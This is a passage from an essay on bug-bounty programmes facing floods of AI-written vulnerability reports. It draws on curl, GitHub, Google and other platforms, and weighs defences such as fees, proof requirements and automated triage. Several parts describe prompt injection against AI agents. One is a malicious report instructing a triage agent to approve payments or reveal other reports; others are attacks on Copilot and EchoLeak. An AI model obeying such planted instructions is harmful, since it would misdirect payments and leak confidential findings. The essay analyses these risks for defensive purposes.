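The evidence on harm is much rougher. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) describes a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners by the testing firm Cobalt. About one in five organisations had confirmed an AI-related incident, and many couldn't say whether they had had one. The most common cause, ahead of prompt injection, was employees using AI tools that their employer had not approved. This accounted for 44% of incidents, none of which a bounty for an AI agent would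 have prevented.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. In Cobalt's tests of AI systems, companies had resolved only 38.4% of serious findings, the lowest rate for any type of system, although it had nearly doubled in a year. Cobalt blames a shortage of staff who understand both security and AI, immature processes, and fixes that depend on the company that supplies the model. Across all kinds of software on HackerOne, the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 in two years, but the number of valid reports still open rose 131%. Both firms sell security testing, so they benefit from alarming numbers. Still, their figures suggest that paying for more reports will do little to protect users if a product's engineers can't keep up with the reports they already have.

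### Machine-written reports

curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, shows how quickly this imbalance can grow. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, credits the bounty with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, for rewards of over $100,000. But the share of reports that turned out to be real fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, and the bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

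Stenberg blamed "AI slop", meaning machine-written reports of flaws that don't exist, along with worse reports from people. By early May 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025* had counted 32 reports that year, of which two were genuine and only six were clearly slop. Reports did not increase meaningfully over the same period at other open-source programmes that pay bounties, including those for Ruby and Node, so curl was unusual at first.

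After the bounty ended, curl kept accepting reports without paying for them. The share of reports that identified real flaws soon returned to about 15% or 16%, and the number of reports doubled again, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Stenberg found that almost every report now involved AI and that most were very good.

The timing makes it uncertain whether ending curl's bounty payments stopped the junk reports. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) reports that several bounty platforms identify February 2026 as the month when more capable models changed what they received. Maintainers of Firefox, Django, the Linux kernel and many other projects also told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, which curl's decision can't explain.

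Good reports also exhausted curl's maintainers. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover. Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, although it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. The release planned for 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Since 26 October, Stenberg has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people can help, although this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

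Other platforms are also receiving more reports of real flaws, along with much more noise. Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026) reports that Standoff, a Russian bounty platform, received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, 126% more than in all of 2025. It accepted 4,700, up from 3,200 in the same months of 2025. By those figures, the share it accepted fell from at least 39% to about 26%, but the number of accepted critical and high-severity flaws rose by 68%. A company that rejected all AI-assisted reports would lose some of its most valuable ones.

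Three large companies have changed their programmes. Intel ended cash rewards in September 2026, according to Kommersant. On 27 July GitHub cut its public rewards and created a better-paid private tier. *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the public rewards fell by at least half at every severity level. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, explaining that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (quoted in Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

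### How much of this concerns agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from general software. An AI tool can search curl's source code for mistakes, but a researcher testing a hosted assistant usually can't see the code. Google's pause did not affect its AI programme, which receives reports of flaws in open-source projects closely linked to Google's AI products. The open-source programme still accepts supply-chain reports (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

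Agent programmes could still be flooded with machine-written reports. A language model can reword an injection endlessly, and each version may produce a slightly different transcript that looks like a new finding. Staff would also need longer to check each report than a claim about ordinary code. This is a guess, because the published figures don't include how many machine-written reports the AI programmes receive.

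The clearest effect on agent reports so far is at GitHub. In a post about the growing volume of weak submissions, GitHub said it generally does not treat prompt injection as a flaw if the user chose to give the content to an AI tool, because "the user decided to trust that content". It applies the same reasoning to malicious code in a repository a user has copied.

This works for a user who runs a stranger's program. It works much less well for a user who asks an agent to check whether the program is safe, or for a maintainer who can't see the instructions hidden in an issue. GitHub still wants reports of ways around its actual security controls, if the attack doesn't require users to actively trust malicious content. Aonan Guan's attack on Copilot, which got past three of GitHub's protections, might qualify, but a triager could use the new wording to reject it. A rule that shortens the queue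 this way may also exclude reports of the attacks agents are most exposed to.

### Which responses are likely to work

Some responses to machine-written reports are stronger than others because of what the reports cost and earn. Suppose a report has a 2% chance of earning $500. It is worth $10 on average to the sender, so it makes sense to send if it costs less than that to produce, even though 49 out of 50 such reports waste the programme's time. Halving the reward reduces the average to $5, which may still exceed the cost. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who helped pioneer bug bounties at Microsoft, told Computer Weekly that any payment can be enough incentive for cheap AI labour.

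Quality bonuses, like the one OpenAI added in November, don't change this calculation for someone who sends junk reports, but they encourage good researchers to spend longer on each report, which saves staff time.

A fee for each report is a more direct deterrent. Firedancer's developers, who write software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, now require researchers to destroy one unit of the currency for every report they want considered for a reward. The researcher loses it even if the report is a duplicate, which nobody outside the company can know in advance. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl because international payments are a burden and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

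Limiting submissions avoids the payments. Under its new rules, GitHub (2026) allows researchers without a sufficient record on HackerOne up to four initial submissions. Four is enough for a newcomer with one good finding, and the limit makes it pointless to send hundreds of guesses from one account. Someone could open more accounts, but HackerOne began checking researchers' identities in the third quarter of 2026.

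**Required proof** may be the best of these measures, because it makes the reporter do the checking. GitHub now rejects reports that describe what an attacker could do without demonstrating it. A transcript of an agent's conversation is weak evidence, because another model could have invented it. A reporter could also fake a server log, so staff need a test they can run themselves. Stenberg also asks for a short opening paragraph written by a person, partly to check that the reporter understands the flaw.

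**Private tiers** give proven researchers faster answers and more money. GitHub pays its private group $20,000 for a high-severity flaw and the public $5,000. The Tokyo event suggests that selected researchers can find a lot, but selection can also exclude good ones. Researchers can qualify for GitHub's tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. A prompt-injection specialist could do excellent work and never qualify if the company keeps classifying the results as known limitations. Agent programmes also need people who are good at manipulating language, and these people may have no record in conventional security.

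**Automated triage** is spreading quickly. HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, told Ng that AI handles 70% of its submissions without human help, and HackerOne uses AI agents to close clear spam and duplicates. The 70% figure doesn't measure how many genuine reports the AI wrongly closes. A programme could have staff review a random sample of closed reports and publish the error rate.

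Reports about agents pose another problem because they often contain a working prompt injection. A triage agent, like the mail assistant, has to read text from strangers, so a malicious report could tell it to approve the payment or reveal unpublished flaws that other people have reported. It should therefore have no access to payments or other reports, and a person should confirm any reward. Used carefully, a triage agent could help more with agent flaws than with ordinary bugs, since it could repeat an attack fifty times on test accounts before staff look at the report.

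### Bounties compared with internal automated testing

Companies can also run AI attackers on their own products, and this already works well for conventional code. AI scanners led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities. People still need to check the results, however. A scan with Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's security team accepted one. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used another Anthropic scanner to find a high-severity flaw that might let a malicious server run code on a user's machine, although Stenberg thinks an attack is unlikely to succeed.

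An internal team has advantages that outsiders lack. The Hacker News points out that it can give an AI tool the whole code base, a list of the threats that matter to the product and a realistic test environment, then run it on every change. For an agent, the team can also run thousands of trials before release, which can reveal attacks that succeed only once in a hundred tries, too rarely to meet a bounty's threshold. It can repeat these trials after each model update, while a bounty researcher has little reason to retest an attack once the company has paid for it.

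HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, argues that people are still better at finding flaws that depend on how an organisation works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse or several harmless behaviours that together allow an account takeover. HackerOne's business depends on that advantage, and she declined to predict how long it will last. The published agent attacks give her argument some support. EchoLeak depended on a preview service in Microsoft Teams that Copilot's defenders had approved for other reasons, and the leak between ChatGPT accounts went through a store of software packages. An automated attacker that could only write emails would have missed both.

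People also did better than a search program in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, and He and colleagues found that automated attackers tend to repeat a few tricks. Both results come from particular tools, and newer ones may search more widely. But a company's assumptions also limit its testing. If engineers believe that a package store is harmless, they may leave it out of the test environment, and then even a better model won't find its flaws.

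Bounties have the opposite weakness, because researchers choose what to test. They tend to concentrate on famous products and flaws that pay well, and they avoid whatever the rules exclude. Moussouris notes that attackers have never followed a programme's scope. A company could use its own testing to cover what its bounty leaves out, and widen that testing with each accepted report. Stenberg's team already turns the demonstrations in good reports into permanent tests for curl. An agent's maker could do the same with the malicious email and the invented contract.
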